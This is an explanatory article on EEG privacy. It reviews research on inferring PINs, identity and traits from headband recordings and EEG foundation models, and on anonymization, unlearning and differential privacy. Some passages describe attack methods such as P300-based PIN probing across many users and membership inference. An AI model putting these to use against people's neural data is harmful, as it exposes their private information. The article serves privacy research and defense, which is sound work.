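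EEG may still contain some information about ability. Fruehlinger and colleagues cite smaller studies, with 74 to 144 people, in which more complex measures of the signal did predict intelligence. *Mapping Executive Function Performance Based on Resting-State EEG in Healthy Individuals*, a review of 63 studies, is also more positive, reporting for example that a faster alpha rhythm tends to go with a better ability to ignore distractions. But many of the studies are small and use different methods, and the large study with a plan published in advance found almost nothing.

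The other challenge in the NeurIPS contest best shows how hard this is. Teams had to predict questionnaire scores for "externalizing" behavior, such as aggression and rule-breaking. The best team scored 0.978 (lower is better), which means its software explained only about 4% of the variation. Only three teams scored below 0.99, even though the organizers had accidentally made the task easier. They forgot to shuffle the test samples, and some teams worked out that neighboring samples probably came from the same person.

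For now, the education level stored in an Emotiv user's profile would probably predict their test scores better than their EEG would.

### Showing people their own PIN

In the attacks that sound most like mind reading, the attacker instead shows people a series of pictures or numbers and looks for brain responses to the ones that are familiar or important to them. About 300 milliseconds after someone notices such an item, the EEG often contains a small bump called the P300.

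At a security conference in 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues reported using an inexpensive Emotiv headset to try to infer private information. They showed volunteers digits, bank cards, faces and maps, and looked for stronger brain responses to the ones that were personally relevant. The method rarely gave a definite answer. On average, it reduced uncertainty about the information by roughly 15% to 40% compared with random guessing.

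*Side-channel attacks against the human brain* (Lange, Massart and colleagues, 2018) examined the PIN attack more closely. Eight people each told the researchers the four-digit code they used most often. The researchers mixed it with five random codes and showed that person each of the six codes 150 times, at about one per second, over 15 minutes.

They needed this repetition because the response to one code is much weaker than the rest of the brain's activity. If that other activity is random, averaging 150 responses reduces it by a factor of about 12 (the square root of 150), while the response stays the same size. Even then, one person's recordings showed no clear difference between the real code and the random ones. The task was easier when the software could first be trained on labeled responses to real and random codes.

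Lange and colleagues concluded that an attacker can recover partial information about a PIN with high probability but would struggle to find the whole code. There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes, and the experiment used only six, which always included the correct one. A number can also seem familiar for other reasons, such as being a birthday.

The researchers suggest that an attacker could get around the large number of possible codes by showing ten codes to each of 1,000 users. Each user would have a one in 1,000 chance of seeing their own PIN, so on average one person would, and the software might be able to identify that PIN. The attacker would have to tolerate false alarms from the other 999 users.

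People may not even have to consciously notice the pictures. *Using EEG-based BCI devices to subliminally probe for private information* (Frank, Hwu and colleagues, including Martinovic, 2017) studied this kind of probing.

### Could a sleep or meditation recording give away a PIN?

Attacks that infer a secret such as a PIN from the brain's response to what a person sees would almost certainly fail on a recording of someone asleep in a dark room. They work only if the attacker controls what the person sees and knows when they saw it, to within a small fraction of a second. A sleep recording contains no such moments, and someone who steals the file later can't control what the person saw while it was being made.

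Guided meditation is slightly different because the company knows what the voice in the app said and when. Software might be able to measure how strongly a listener's brain responded to particular words. But all listeners hear the same script, and a sentence about breathing doesn't test whether someone recognizes a bank card.

A company could add the names of brands or towns to a meditation script and compare customers' responses over many sessions. It might also try this at night, since laboratory studies have found that the sleeping brain still responds differently to a person's own name. Either would be a new experiment on its customers, because their old recordings don't contain responses to the added words.

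Headsets that people wear while they work are a bigger concern. The ethicist Marcello Ienca told Scientific American that signals in the first few hundred milliseconds after someone perceives something could reveal how their attention and decisions relate to it. A company that recorded EEG and screen contents could match the two, and over months a user might see the same logo or politician's face hundreds of times. Ienca and the legal scholar Nita Farahany worry that neural privacy laws focus on raw brain data and neglect what can be inferred by combining it with other digital data. Those inferences might include someone's political allegiances.

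### Words and pictures from outside the skull

Decoding means working out what someone is seeing, hearing or thinking from their brain activity. Results vary greatly with the equipment. Functional MRI, which follows blood flow, shows precisely where the brain is active, but it is slow and needs a room-sized machine. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is as fast as EEG and less affected by the skull, but it normally needs a magnetically shielded room.

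Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin reported in 2023 that they could use MRI to recover the gist of stories people heard, and even of short stories they silently imagined telling. The researchers first had to scan each person for about 16 hours. Software trained on other people's scans did little better than chance, and participants could disrupt the decoding by thinking about something else, such as counting or naming animals.

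Two projects at Meta allow a comparison between MEG and EEG. In 2023, Alexandre Défossez and colleagues used three seconds of brain activity to identify which piece of speech a person was hearing. In 2025, Jarod Lévy and colleagues tried to reconstruct sentences from brain activity while people typed them. Their method relied heavily on activity related to moving the fingers, so it would not work on someone who was only thinking of a sentence.

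In 2025, Haitao Wu and colleagues reported one of the stronger results for identifying pictures from EEG. Their software had to choose which of 200 images a person had seen, and none of those images were in its training data.

| Study | Equipment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Défossez and colleagues | MEG | Pick the right piece of speech from more than 1,000 | Up to 41% correct on average |
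| Lévy and colleagues | MEG | Reconstruct typed sentences | 32% of characters wrong |
| Lévy and colleagues | EEG | Reconstruct typed sentences | 67% of characters wrong |
| Haitao Wu and colleagues | EEG | Pick the right image from 200 | 51% correct |

The last result is about 100 times better than guessing, but it relied on software trained on the same person's responses to thousands of other pictures. It also relied on showing the volunteers each test picture 80 times and averaging the responses.

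OmniEEG-Bench, published in June 2026, shows how much harder the task becomes when a model wasn't trained on recordings from the person being tested. It uses a dataset from the same picture experiments, but the models only have to determine whether the object in the picture was biological. This was still among the hardest tasks for foundation models. They also had great difficulty determining which of two speakers a person was paying attention to, and whether someone was hearing normal speech or the same speech played backward.

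### Results that failed a control test

Some of the most striking EEG claims have failed when other researchers checked them. In 2017, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that software could identify, with about 83% accuracy, which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. But they had shown the pictures in blocks, one kind of object per block, and had trained and tested the software on data from the same blocks.

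Because EEG drifts slowly during a session, the software could detect when a piece of signal was recorded, and the timing revealed the kind of object in the picture. When Ren Li, Jeffrey Siskind and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pictures in random order, accuracy fell to about chance. The same kind of mistake inflated many of the scores for identifying people within one session.

Claims that models can turn EEG into text have a different problem: the models may not have relied on the EEG. Several seemed to use people's EEG to reconstruct the sentences they were reading. In 2024, Hyejeong Jo and colleagues pointed out that researchers had been giving these models the correct previous words while testing them on the next one. A language model can often guess the next word from those words alone. When Jo and colleagues replaced the EEG with random noise, the models did about as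 well.

Researchers who make new claims about reading words from headband recordings should at least show the words or pictures in random order and repeat the analysis with noise in place of the brain signal.

Decoding silent inner speech has worked better with electrodes inside the brain. Scientific American describes a 2024 study in which Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology decoded internal dialogue, limited to an extremely small vocabulary, from two people with implants. Unlike electrodes on the forehead, implants can record from particular groups of neurons.

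Some dream content can be predicted from MRI scans. In 2013, Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues in Japan had three people fall asleep in a scanner, woke each of them about 200 times and asked what they had seen. Software trained on scans of the same people looking at pictures could then predict, better than chance, whether a dream had included things like a car or a woman. A headband company records its customers' sleep, but it doesn't have MRI scans of them, or any record of their dreams unless it asks them every morning.

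## Does a trained model still give away the people in its data?

Training an AI model on brain recordings produces a set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model processes new recordings. The training recordings are not stored as files in the model, so a company could keep them private or delete them and argue that the model contains no one's brain data. Whether that is right depends on what the weights retain and which parts of the system other people can access.

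### Weights, embeddings and outputs

Developers often train a brain foundation model by hiding pieces of recordings and having the model fill them in. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce its error. Over many batches, the weights come to reflect patterns that many people share.

A trained model usually can't store all of its training data. Tech Times UK reports that Interaxon trained its model on about 50,000 hours of recordings, which would be roughly 184 billion samples if they all came from four-electrode headbands. If the model had, for example, 100 million weights, that would be more than 1,800 samples per weight. It could still retain traces of some recordings, especially unusual ones.

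The trained model turns each short stretch of a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the signal. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, studied three public models, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, which turn five seconds from 19 electrodes (19,000 samples) into 200 or 512 numbers. A smaller program can then turn the embedding into an output, such as a sleep stage.

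| What exists | Who can usually reach it | Numbers per eight-hour night |
|---|---|---|
| Recording from four electrodes | The company, and anyone it shares recordings with | About 29 million |
| Embeddings (200 numbers every five seconds) | The company, and partners if it shares them | About 1.2 million |
| Sleep stages (one every 30 seconds) | The user, the app and the company | 960 |
| Weights | The company, and everyone if it publishes the model | None, because the file stays the same size |

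An embedding describes the person whose recording the model processed, who may not be in the training data. Of the items in the table, only the weights could reveal the people in the training data to someone who has none of their recordings. At a headband company, though, the customers who use the model every night may also have supplied its training data.

Some developers leave the recordings on phones or hospital computers and collect only the changes each device computes to the model's weights. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that someone who sees those changes may be able to infer training samples or personal traits from them.

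### Was this person in the training data?

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record or person's data was used to train a model. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that this could work on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, even if the attacker could only submit records and see the model's outputs. One of their tests used hospital discharge data.

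The attack relies on models often doing slightly better on their training data. With a brain foundation model, an attacker could hide part of Ana's recording, have the model fill the gap and measure the error. A low error alone is weak evidence that her recording was in the training data, because Ana may have a regular alpha rhythm that is easy to predict. A more careful attacker trains several similar models, some with Ana's recording and some without, and checks which group's errors are closer to the real model's.

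The attacker must already have a recording of Ana. *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021) notes that most successful attacks also need some of the training data, or at least similar samples. The attacker then learns only that Ana was in the training data. If the model was trained on Muse recordings, this mostly reveals that she used a Muse. If a hospital trained it only on people with epilepsy, this reveals her diagnosis.

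No one appears to have published such a test on the original training data of an EEG foundation model. The closest evidence comes from heart recordings. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of model on five public collections of electrocardiograms, one collection at a time. They then tried to tell the people in each collection from people in the others.

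With access to embeddings, their attack achieved a perfect area under the curve (AUC) of 1.0 for two of the four models on two small collections. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the largest collection, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.69. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of outsiders, the attack found at most 28% of the people in that collection.

The attack could have reached its perfect scores just by recognizing the recording equipment, even if the model had memorized nothing about anyone. It measured how close a person's embedding was to the embeddings of known participants, and all the outsiders came from other collections, with different equipment and patients. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They argue, correctly, that revealing which institution a recording came from is also a privacy risk, but it is a different risk from a model remembering one of its patients.

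Even with the 28% figure, the attack would produce mostly false alarms in a large population. Suppose a company trained its model on 5,000 of its 500,000 users. The attack would correctly flag about 1,400 of those 5,000 and wrongly flag 4,950 other users, so only about 22% of flagged users would have been in the training data.

### Reading the power spectrum from an embedding

*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) is the broadest privacy test of EEG foundation models so far. It examines what someone could learn from the embeddings of BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT without seeing the recordings. The main tests used 20 of the PhysioNet volunteers and 16 electrodes. Tai also tested LaBraM on adults' sleep recordings, a 54-channel laboratory dataset and hospital recordings of children.

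The membership tests performed weakly, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.70. But Tai tested only whether someone could tell which examples had trained a small classifier added on top of each foundation model. The foundation models stayed unchanged, so the results don't apply to the people whose recordings originally trained them. Testing whether those people can be detected would require retraining the models, which Tai left for later work.

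The embeddings revealed much more about the power spectrum. In the main tests, Tai trained a decoder, a small program that estimates the spectrum from an embedding, on 13 people and tested it on the other seven. The score was the correlation between the estimated and real spectra, minus the best correlation the same method achieved with random or shuffled embeddings, so a score of 0 would mean the embeddings were no help.

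Tai also used the decoded spectra to pick out individuals. For this test, the attacker had labeled reference recordings of every candidate.

| Model and recordings | People | Spectrum score for new people | Right person picked, with references | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT, PhysioNet | 20 | 0.48 | 93% | 5% |
| LaBraM, PhysioNet | 20 | 0.32 | 64% | 5% |
| EEGPT, PhysioNet | 20 | 0.41 | 65% | 5% |
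| LaBraM, sleep with two channels | 13 | 0.54 | 14% | 8% |
| LaBraM, 54 channels | 18 | 0.31 | 60% | 6% |
| LaBraM, children in hospital | 23 | 0.46 | 44% | 4% |

The spectrum scores are well above zero but far from perfect, so the embedding retains part of the spectrum. That includes some of the information other software uses to estimate age or tell people apart, although Tai didn't try to estimate age or illness from the embedding.

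Tai did show one practical use for LaBraM's embeddings. A simple classifier used embeddings of sleep recordings to identify new people's sleep stages correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the most common stage. A partner that received only embeddings could therefore roughly work out when someone was awake, dreaming or in deep sleep.

A decoder trained on one model's embeddings also worked on another's after a simple mathematical conversion. Someone could therefore develop most of an attack on a public model before using it on a private one. They would still need to run some of the same recordings through both models to work out the conversion.

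The identity results need more caution. In the PhysioNet tests, the reference and test windows came from the same recording, so the scores have the usual weakness of single-session results. BIOT still scored 82% when Tai left a time gap between the two, but the cap stayed on throughout. The sleep recordings, with only two channels, are the closest to a headband's, and identification from their decoded spectrum was little better than guessing. Comparing the embeddings directly raised the accuracy to only 20%.

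Tai did not recover anyone's waveform or infer a diagnosis. The method also requires reference recordings to identify a person, so someone who had only a stranger's embeddings could not use it to identify that stranger.

### Why models keep identity

A model's embeddings can differ from person to person even if its developers didn't train it to recognize people. Lin and colleagues ran three EEG models, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, on four datasets of 17 to 65 people each, covering mental arithmetic, lack of sleep, Alzheimer's disease and stress. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, differences between people accounted for 13 to 89 times as much of the variation in the embeddings as they would in random numbers.

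Adapting the models to a task made this worse. The share of variation due to differences between people rose in every combination, by 10 to 63 percentage points, even though the tasks were unrelated to identity.

People can be recognized from a model's embeddings partly because each person's EEG power spectrum has a characteristic slope and height. When Lin and colleagues removed this spectral background from the recordings, a simple classifier became 9 to 19 percentage points worse at recognizing people from LaBraM's and CBraMod's embeddings. It recognized people from REVE's embeddings just as well as before, so those embeddings must contain other identifying information.

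These results are compatible with Fallahi and colleagues' finding that LaBraM performed close to chance when it compared Emotiv users across sessions. Lin and colleagues measured differences within small laboratory datasets. In the Alzheimer's dataset, each person had only one recording, so a badly placed electrode would count as a difference between people. An embedding can contain a lot of information that separates 65 recordings and still be poor at matching strangers across two sessions with a cheap headset.

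*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) used EEG recordings of fifteen people who watched emotional film clips in three sessions. Bindra trained a small model on the first two sessions to recognize the emotion, then trained a linear classifier to identify the person from the model's internal features. On the third session, the classifier picked the right person 48% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

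Three other kinds of classifier were right 35% to 43% of the time. When Bindra shuffled the names in the training data, the accuracy of all four fell to chance, which rules out some simple errors in the test. Although the model was trained only to recognize emotions, it had kept enough information to identify people in a new session.

This was not a foundation model, and its input was EEG already summarized as activity in five frequency bands at 62 electrodes. Bindra repeated the test with only three random starting points and calls the result directional evidence. The study doesn't report how well people could be identified from the original band values, so it is unclear how much identifying information the model had discarded.

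Developers can remove some of the identity information from a trained model. Bindra deleted the 12 directions in the internal features that best separated people, which lowered the linear classifier's accuracy from 48% to about 30% without hurting emotion recognition. Lin and colleagues used a more thorough method that reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to chance, but a more flexible classifier still recovered some of the identity information, especially from REVE.

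Removing identity information improved accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points in the main tests on tasks where the same person appears in both conditions, such as rest and mental arithmetic. A company may therefore have a commercial reason to remove it, since a model that relies on identity cues can be worse at detecting what someone is doing.

### Learning from people or memorizing them

Memorization means the model reveals something about a person because that person's data was in the training set. A model that has learned how sleep changes with age can estimate a new user's age without memorizing anyone.

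*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with tuberculosis. A good model should suspect the disease in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not in one with high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's record in the training data included tuberculosis.

The researchers tested a model trained on hospital records, which consist of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests rather than body signals. They gave the model part of a training patient's record, with the codes for a sensitive condition removed, and had it generate the rest many times. They counted a prediction as positive if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the generated records.

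The model made no positive predictions when given only basic details such as age and sex. When given the first 50 codes, it made 202 positive predictions of mental health conditions, and 72% were correct, though it found only 11% of the patients who had such a condition. An attacker who already knew more about someone could learn more from the model.

Many of those predictions may come from ordinary medical reasoning. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which the researchers consider a reasonable inference. They were more concerned that it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a history of falls. But heavy drinking causes falls, so this prediction too could reflect a general pattern. To find out, researchers could train a second model without that patient and see whether it makes the same prediction, the comparison the EDPB describes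 in its test for inferences.

Tonekaboni and colleagues note that people have recovered passages of training text from language models. No one appears to have published a case of recovering a training recording from an EEG foundation model. That is mildly reassuring, but few people seem to have tried. A headband company's model may also be trained on hundreds of nights from the same person, which gives it more chances to memorize that person's data. The average risk across all users could therefore understate the risk to the people most exposed.

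### What companies gain by keeping recordings private

Companies have a good argument that sharing a model's outputs exposes much less than sharing recordings. A night of sleep stages contains 960 labels, each with one of about five values. Nobody can use these labels to compute an alpha peak or search for signs of epilepsy, as they could with the raw recording.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also limit how often people query it, look for suspicious use and shut it down. It can't do any of this with recordings others have downloaded. Sharing embeddings falls between the two. Tai writes that an embedding can be much safer than the raw waveform in one sense and still unsafe in another.

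The protection depends on which outputs the company provides. In the heart study, one type of model produced a score for how well it could fill in hidden parts of a recording, which a real service might return as a quality score. On one small collection, that score revealed membership better than the embeddings did (AUC 0.94 versus 0.75), but on the largest collection, the same model's score was useless for detecting membership. A sleep stage would probably reveal far less about membership, but a dementia risk score is itself sensitive.

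Keeping recordings private protects users only from outsiders, because the company still has the originals.

### Deleting someone after training

If a user asks a company to delete her data, erasing her recordings protects her a lot even if the model stays the same. Nobody can steal the recordings from the company later, use them to recognize her in a new account or run a future disease detector on them. The company can also leave her out of its next model. To be thorough, it also has to erase her embeddings, backups and any copies it made for training.

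None of this changes the existing weights. Each training step combines data from many recordings, and later steps build on the result, so no set of weights belongs to one person. The surest way to remove her influence is to retrain the model from scratch without her recordings. Retraining for every request is expensive, but a company could collect requests and leave out all those users' recordings whenever it trains a new version.

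Researchers have developed a method that requires less retraining, but it has to be set up before the first training run. The developer divides the users into groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines the models' answers. If Interaxon had split its 50,000 hours into 20 equal groups, removing one person would mean retraining one model on about 2,500 hours, roughly the amount used to train LaBraM. But each model would learn from less data, which could make the combined system less accurate.

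Another approach adjusts the finished weights to approximate a model that was never trained on the person's data. It is hard to check whether this has worked. Membership inference is an obvious test, but if it couldn't detect the person before the adjustment, its failure to do so afterward isn't evidence that the adjustment worked. Removing identity from embeddings, as Lin and colleagues did, makes people harder to recognize but doesn't remove what the model learned from their data.

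Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's data can affect the model, could reduce the problem in advance.

Removing identifiers before training can make deletion harder. If a company has stripped both names and account codes from its training copy, it can't easily look up which recordings to remove when a user asks. It could search for exact matches to the recordings in the user's account, but only before deleting the account copy. A company that wants to honor deletion requests therefore has a reason to keep a code, but the code also makes the recordings easier to trace back to the user.

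Deleting the model also doesn't remove copies outside the company's control. If the company has published the weights, other developers may have downloaded them and built their own models from them, and those models would remain unchanged.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a trained model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set, directly or through queries, is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, European regulators can order it to erase the model. The US Federal Trade Commission used a similar remedy in 2021, when it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

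## Can the signal itself be anonymized and stay useful?

Removing names and codes leaves the brain signal unchanged, so anyone with a reference recording and good matching software can still try to identify the person. Researchers have therefore tried to alter the signal, or the numbers computed from it, so that software can no longer recognize the person but can still perform useful tasks such as identifying sleep stages.

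### Rewriting the signal with a neural network

In *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to anonymize EEG signals while keeping them useful. They used two-channel recordings of 35 people aged 25 to 60 sleeping at home, a setup closer to a consumer headband than that used for most research data.

The researchers first trained two ordinary programs on the original recordings. One identified sleep stages and the other identified the sleeper. They then froze both programs and trained a third, the rewriting network, which takes in a piece of signal and produces an altered version. The two frozen programs processed each altered version, and the training software adjusted the rewriting network to make this total as small as possible:

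total = 2,000 × sleep-staging error − 25 × identification error + change to the signal

The minus sign makes the total shrink when the identifier makes more mistakes. The last term is the average squared difference between the old and new signals, which keeps the new signal roughly the same shape. The three quantities are on different scales, so the weights don't mean that sleep staging mattered 80 times as much as identity.

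The identifier recognized 86% of the original segments but only 3% of the rewritten ones, about the rate expected from guessing among 35 people. Sleep-staging accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%. The loss was larger for REM sleep, where the F1 score (which penalizes both missed and false detections) fell from 0.75 to 0.67.

Fuhrmeister and colleagues then trained a new identifier from scratch on the rewritten recordings. It was right 65% of the time, about 23 times the rate expected from guessing. When they repeated the experiment with a different sleep-staging program, the old identifier scored 1% and a new one scored 62%. The rewriting removed the cues the first identifier relied on but left many others.

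An attacker needs rewritten recordings with names attached to train such an identifier. A headset company could easily make them from its customers' accounts. An outsider with a few named recordings would also need a copy of the rewriting network, or a leak of rewritten recordings that still had names.

The 86% and 65% are probably both too high for matching across nights. Most people in the dataset had two nights of recordings, and the researchers put 80% of the data in the training set and 20% in the test set. They don't say whether they kept the nights apart, but they report results for every person. Holding out one of two nights for each person would have put about half the data in the test set, so some nights almost certainly contributed to both sets. The identifiers could then have used the fit of the electrodes or the electrical noise in the bedroom that night. This experiment can't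 show how much, if at all, that raised the two figures.

Some people also remained much easier to recognize than others. Fuhrmeister and colleagues suggest finding these people before any release and leaving out their recordings. That would help under the EDPB's draft guidelines, which require the risk to be negligible for every person in the data. But which people were easiest to recognize depended on the sleep-staging program used in training, so a company would have to check again whenever it changed its method.

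### Making people's recordings more alike

In *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) describe a method that doesn't need a neural network. They used two public laboratory datasets in which people imagined moving parts of their body, such as the left or right hand. One dataset has nine people and 22 electrodes, and the other has 54 people and 20 electrodes. Everyone had two sessions.

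Their method changes a table called the covariance matrix, which describes how the signals at different electrodes vary together:

C = (1 ÷ t) · X · Xᵀ

X is a piece of the recording with one row per electrode, t is the number of samples, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry on the table's diagonal is the power at one electrode. Each entry off the diagonal shows how strongly two electrodes' signals rise and fall together. With 22 electrodes, the table contains 253 different numbers, while a four-electrode Muse would give only 10.

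The method first filters out everything below 8 Hz or above 30 Hz. It then has two main steps, which are easiest to follow with a single electrode and invented numbers:

1. **Align the averages.** Suppose Ana's average power is 4 and the average for the whole group is 9. Multiplying her signal by 1.5 raises her average power to 9, because power grows with the square of the signal. For many electrodes, the multiplier is a matrix, W = L · Lₐ⁻¹, where L and Lₐ are matrix versions of the square roots of the group's average table and Ana's.
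2. **Align the spread.** Ana's power still varies from trial to trial, perhaps by less than other people's. If her trials typically differ from the average by 0.2 on a logarithmic scale and the group's by 0.4, the method doubles each of her differences.

Muhaimin and Nagarajan applied the first step at 90% strength and the second at 35% or 60%, depending on the dataset. Two optional steps made little difference. The researchers calculated each person's adjustments from the first session and reused them on the second. The method therefore requires knowing whose recording is being altered, so a company would have to apply it before deleting the account codes.

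They tested the altered recordings with five attacks that use the covariance matrix. Each attack was trained on altered recordings from the first session and then used to identify people in altered recordings from the second. Among nine people, the strongest attack's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 15.6%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Among 54 people, it fell from 90.8% to 9.9%, which is still about five times the accuracy of guessing.

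The alterations also made it harder to tell which movement people had imagined. In the smaller dataset, which had four movements to choose from, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 64.9%. In the larger one, which had two, it fell from 65.1% to 63.0%. Each time, the software lost about a seventh of its advantage over guessing. Another program lost nearly half of its advantage on the larger dataset, so the loss depends on how the data is used. A sleep company would lose much more with this version, because the filter removes the slow waves of deep sleep.

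Longer recordings did not undo the protection against these attacks. In the smaller dataset, one method of pooling 50 unaltered trials raised identification from 88.3% to 100%. With altered recordings, no pooling method beat guessing by more than two percentage points. This is encouraging because a headband company might combine hundreds of nights of recordings from one user.

Muhaimin and Nagarajan warn that their method does not protect against attacks that analyze the signal in other ways. They tested two such attacks. The first used only the strength of the signal at each electrode, and altering the signal reduced its accuracy from 84.3% to 72.7% among nine people and from 69.0% to 33.6% among 54. The second, a neural network called EEGNet, learned its own features from the signal and still identified the person in 83.3% of altered trials in the smaller dataset and 38.1% in the larger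 one.

The study's strongest attack identified the correct person among nine 83.3% of the time. The 15.6% figure in the paper's abstract applies only to the kind of attack the method was designed to stop.

### Adding calibrated noise

Both defenses depend on which attacks their designers thought to test. Differential privacy instead guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what a company releases. That limit holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

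Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. A method is differentially private if, for every possible set of results:

chance of the result from D ≤ e^ε × chance of the result from D′ + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε is stronger. With ε = 1, a result that had a 1% chance without Ana's data could have at most about a 2.7% chance with it. An attacker who sees the result therefore learns little about Ana, whatever else the attacker knows. The other number, δ (delta), allows for a tiny chance that this protection fails.

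Sadiq and Toorani tested this on hospital EEG from 17 patients, five of them with epilepsy. They summarized each patient's recordings as 363 numbers, 11 for each of 33 electrodes, including the strength of the main frequency bands. They rescaled the numbers and then shrank any patient's list that was too long, in the geometric sense:

length = √(sum of the squares of all 363 numbers) ≤ 2

Replacing one patient with another can then change the data by a distance of at most 4, which happens when the two lists point in opposite directions. The software used this limit to calculate how much random noise to add to every number. Sadiq and Toorani set δ to one in 100,000 and tried six values of ε:

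| ε | How much likelier one person's data can make a result (e^ε) | Typical size of the noise | Correlation between original and noisy numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 28.1 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 14.9 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 8.0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 148 times | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 485 million times | 1.2 | 0.07 |

The noise destroyed almost all of the information at every setting. Even at ε = 20, which guarantees practically no privacy, the noisy numbers had almost no relation to the originals.

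This happens because 363 numbers with a combined length of at most 2 have a typical size of at most 2 ÷ √363, or about 0.1. At ε = 10, the noise is about 19 times larger. The same would happen with 363 numbers of any kind, so the result is weak evidence about EEG in particular.

Sadiq and Toorani also tested whether software could still detect epilepsy. With the original numbers, it classified 12 of the 17 patients correctly, including three of the five with epilepsy. Answering "no epilepsy" for everyone would also have been right for 12. With noise at ε = 10, the software labeled all 17 as having epilepsy. A second type of noise preserved somewhat more information, but the software was still right for only four patients, even though the noise was only about a nineteenth as large as the formal guarantee requires.

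The study was small, and the researchers didn't test any attacks. The rescaling also used the patients' own data, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Muhaimin and Nagarajan had the same problem when they added this kind of noise to covariance matrices. At ε = 1, one version of the noise was roughly 1,000 times as large as a typical diagonal entry. Accuracy at recognizing the imagined movement fell to between 29% and 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their guarantee was also narrower, because it covered a single trial of a few seconds rather than all of a person's recordings.

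Differential privacy works much better for averages over large groups. If a company published the average of 10,000 customers' lists, replacing one customer could change the average by at most 4 ÷ 10,000. At ε = 1, the noise would shrink from 14.9 to about 0.0015, small enough to leave a typical value of 0.1 almost intact. A company could therefore publish how sleep changes with age across its customers without revealing much about any one of them, but it could not expect each customer's recording to stay useful if published this way.

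Adding the noise during training protects the people in the training data, but it doesn't hide anything in a recording that a customer later feeds into the model. Tai found that training only the final classifier this way left the power spectrum just as readable from a foundation model's embeddings, as expected, since that training doesn't change the embeddings.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

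Without a mathematical guarantee, a low score shows only that one attack failed. The table compares how each defense performed against the attacks it was built to stop and against different or newly trained ones. It includes an older method from Lubin Meng and colleagues, which adds a small learned pattern to each person's signal. Muhaimin and Nagarajan rebuilt that method and tested it on the nine-person dataset.

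| Defense | Attack it was built to stop | Before → after | Another attack | Before → after | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmeister and colleagues, 35 people | Identifier trained on original recordings | 86% → 3% | New identifier trained on rewritten recordings | 86% → 65% | 3% |
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan, 9 people | Strongest covariance attack | 91% → 16% | EEGNet | 94% → 83% | 11% |
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan, 54 people | Strongest covariance attack | 91% → 10% | EEGNet | 79% → 38% | 2% |
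| Meng and colleagues, 9 people | EEGNet | 69% → 9% | Strongest covariance attack | 91% → 91% | 11% |

In tests on nine people, Meng and colleagues' pattern confused EEGNet but did nothing against covariance attacks, while Muhaimin and Nagarajan's method did the reverse. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older pattern, which Meng's group designed for cases where only the training recordings are altered. Combining the two might work better, but Muhaimin and Nagarajan say it is still unknown whether one release can resist both kinds of attack.

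To test a defense fairly, researchers should assume that the attacker knows how it works. Cryptographers assume the same about codes because methods can leak, for example when employees change jobs. Researchers should train several kinds of new identification models on the altered recordings and test them on nights not used in training. They should also report results for the most recognizable people, since a low average identification rate can hide a few who are easy to identify.

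By this standard, Muhaimin and Nagarajan's test is better than most. They trained their attacks on altered recordings and tested them on recordings from another day. But they did not give the attacker the adjustments made for each person, and they leave that harder test to future work.

Designers can also train the defense against an attacker that adapts. Fuhrmeister and colleagues kept their identifier frozen, so the rewriting network only had to exploit one program's weaknesses. Retraining the identifier on the latest rewritten signals every few rounds would have forced the network to remove cues that a new identifier could use. This would probably lower the 65%, but also make sleep staging somewhat less accurate than it already is.

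### Does hiding identity also hide illness?

Sadiq and Toorani's noise ruined the detection of epilepsy along with almost everything else in the data. The other two defenses leave the signal much more useful. Neither Fuhrmeister and colleagues nor Muhaimin and Nagarajan tested whether software could still detect an illness in their altered recordings, but there are good reasons to think it often could.

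Fuhrmeister and colleagues designed their network to preserve sleep stages, which can reveal private traits. The SleepFM-2 study detected a history of depression from an ordinary sleep report almost as well as from the full laboratory recording. A rewritten recording that still yields a good sleep report may therefore also reveal a history of depression. The rewritten signals also kept a power spectrum similar to the original, and the spectrum contains signs of age.

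Tai found a similar gap when adding noise to embeddings. The noise made people harder to identify, but even at high levels, software could still estimate part of the power spectrum. A simple model in the paper helps explain why:

correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + noise power ÷ signal power)

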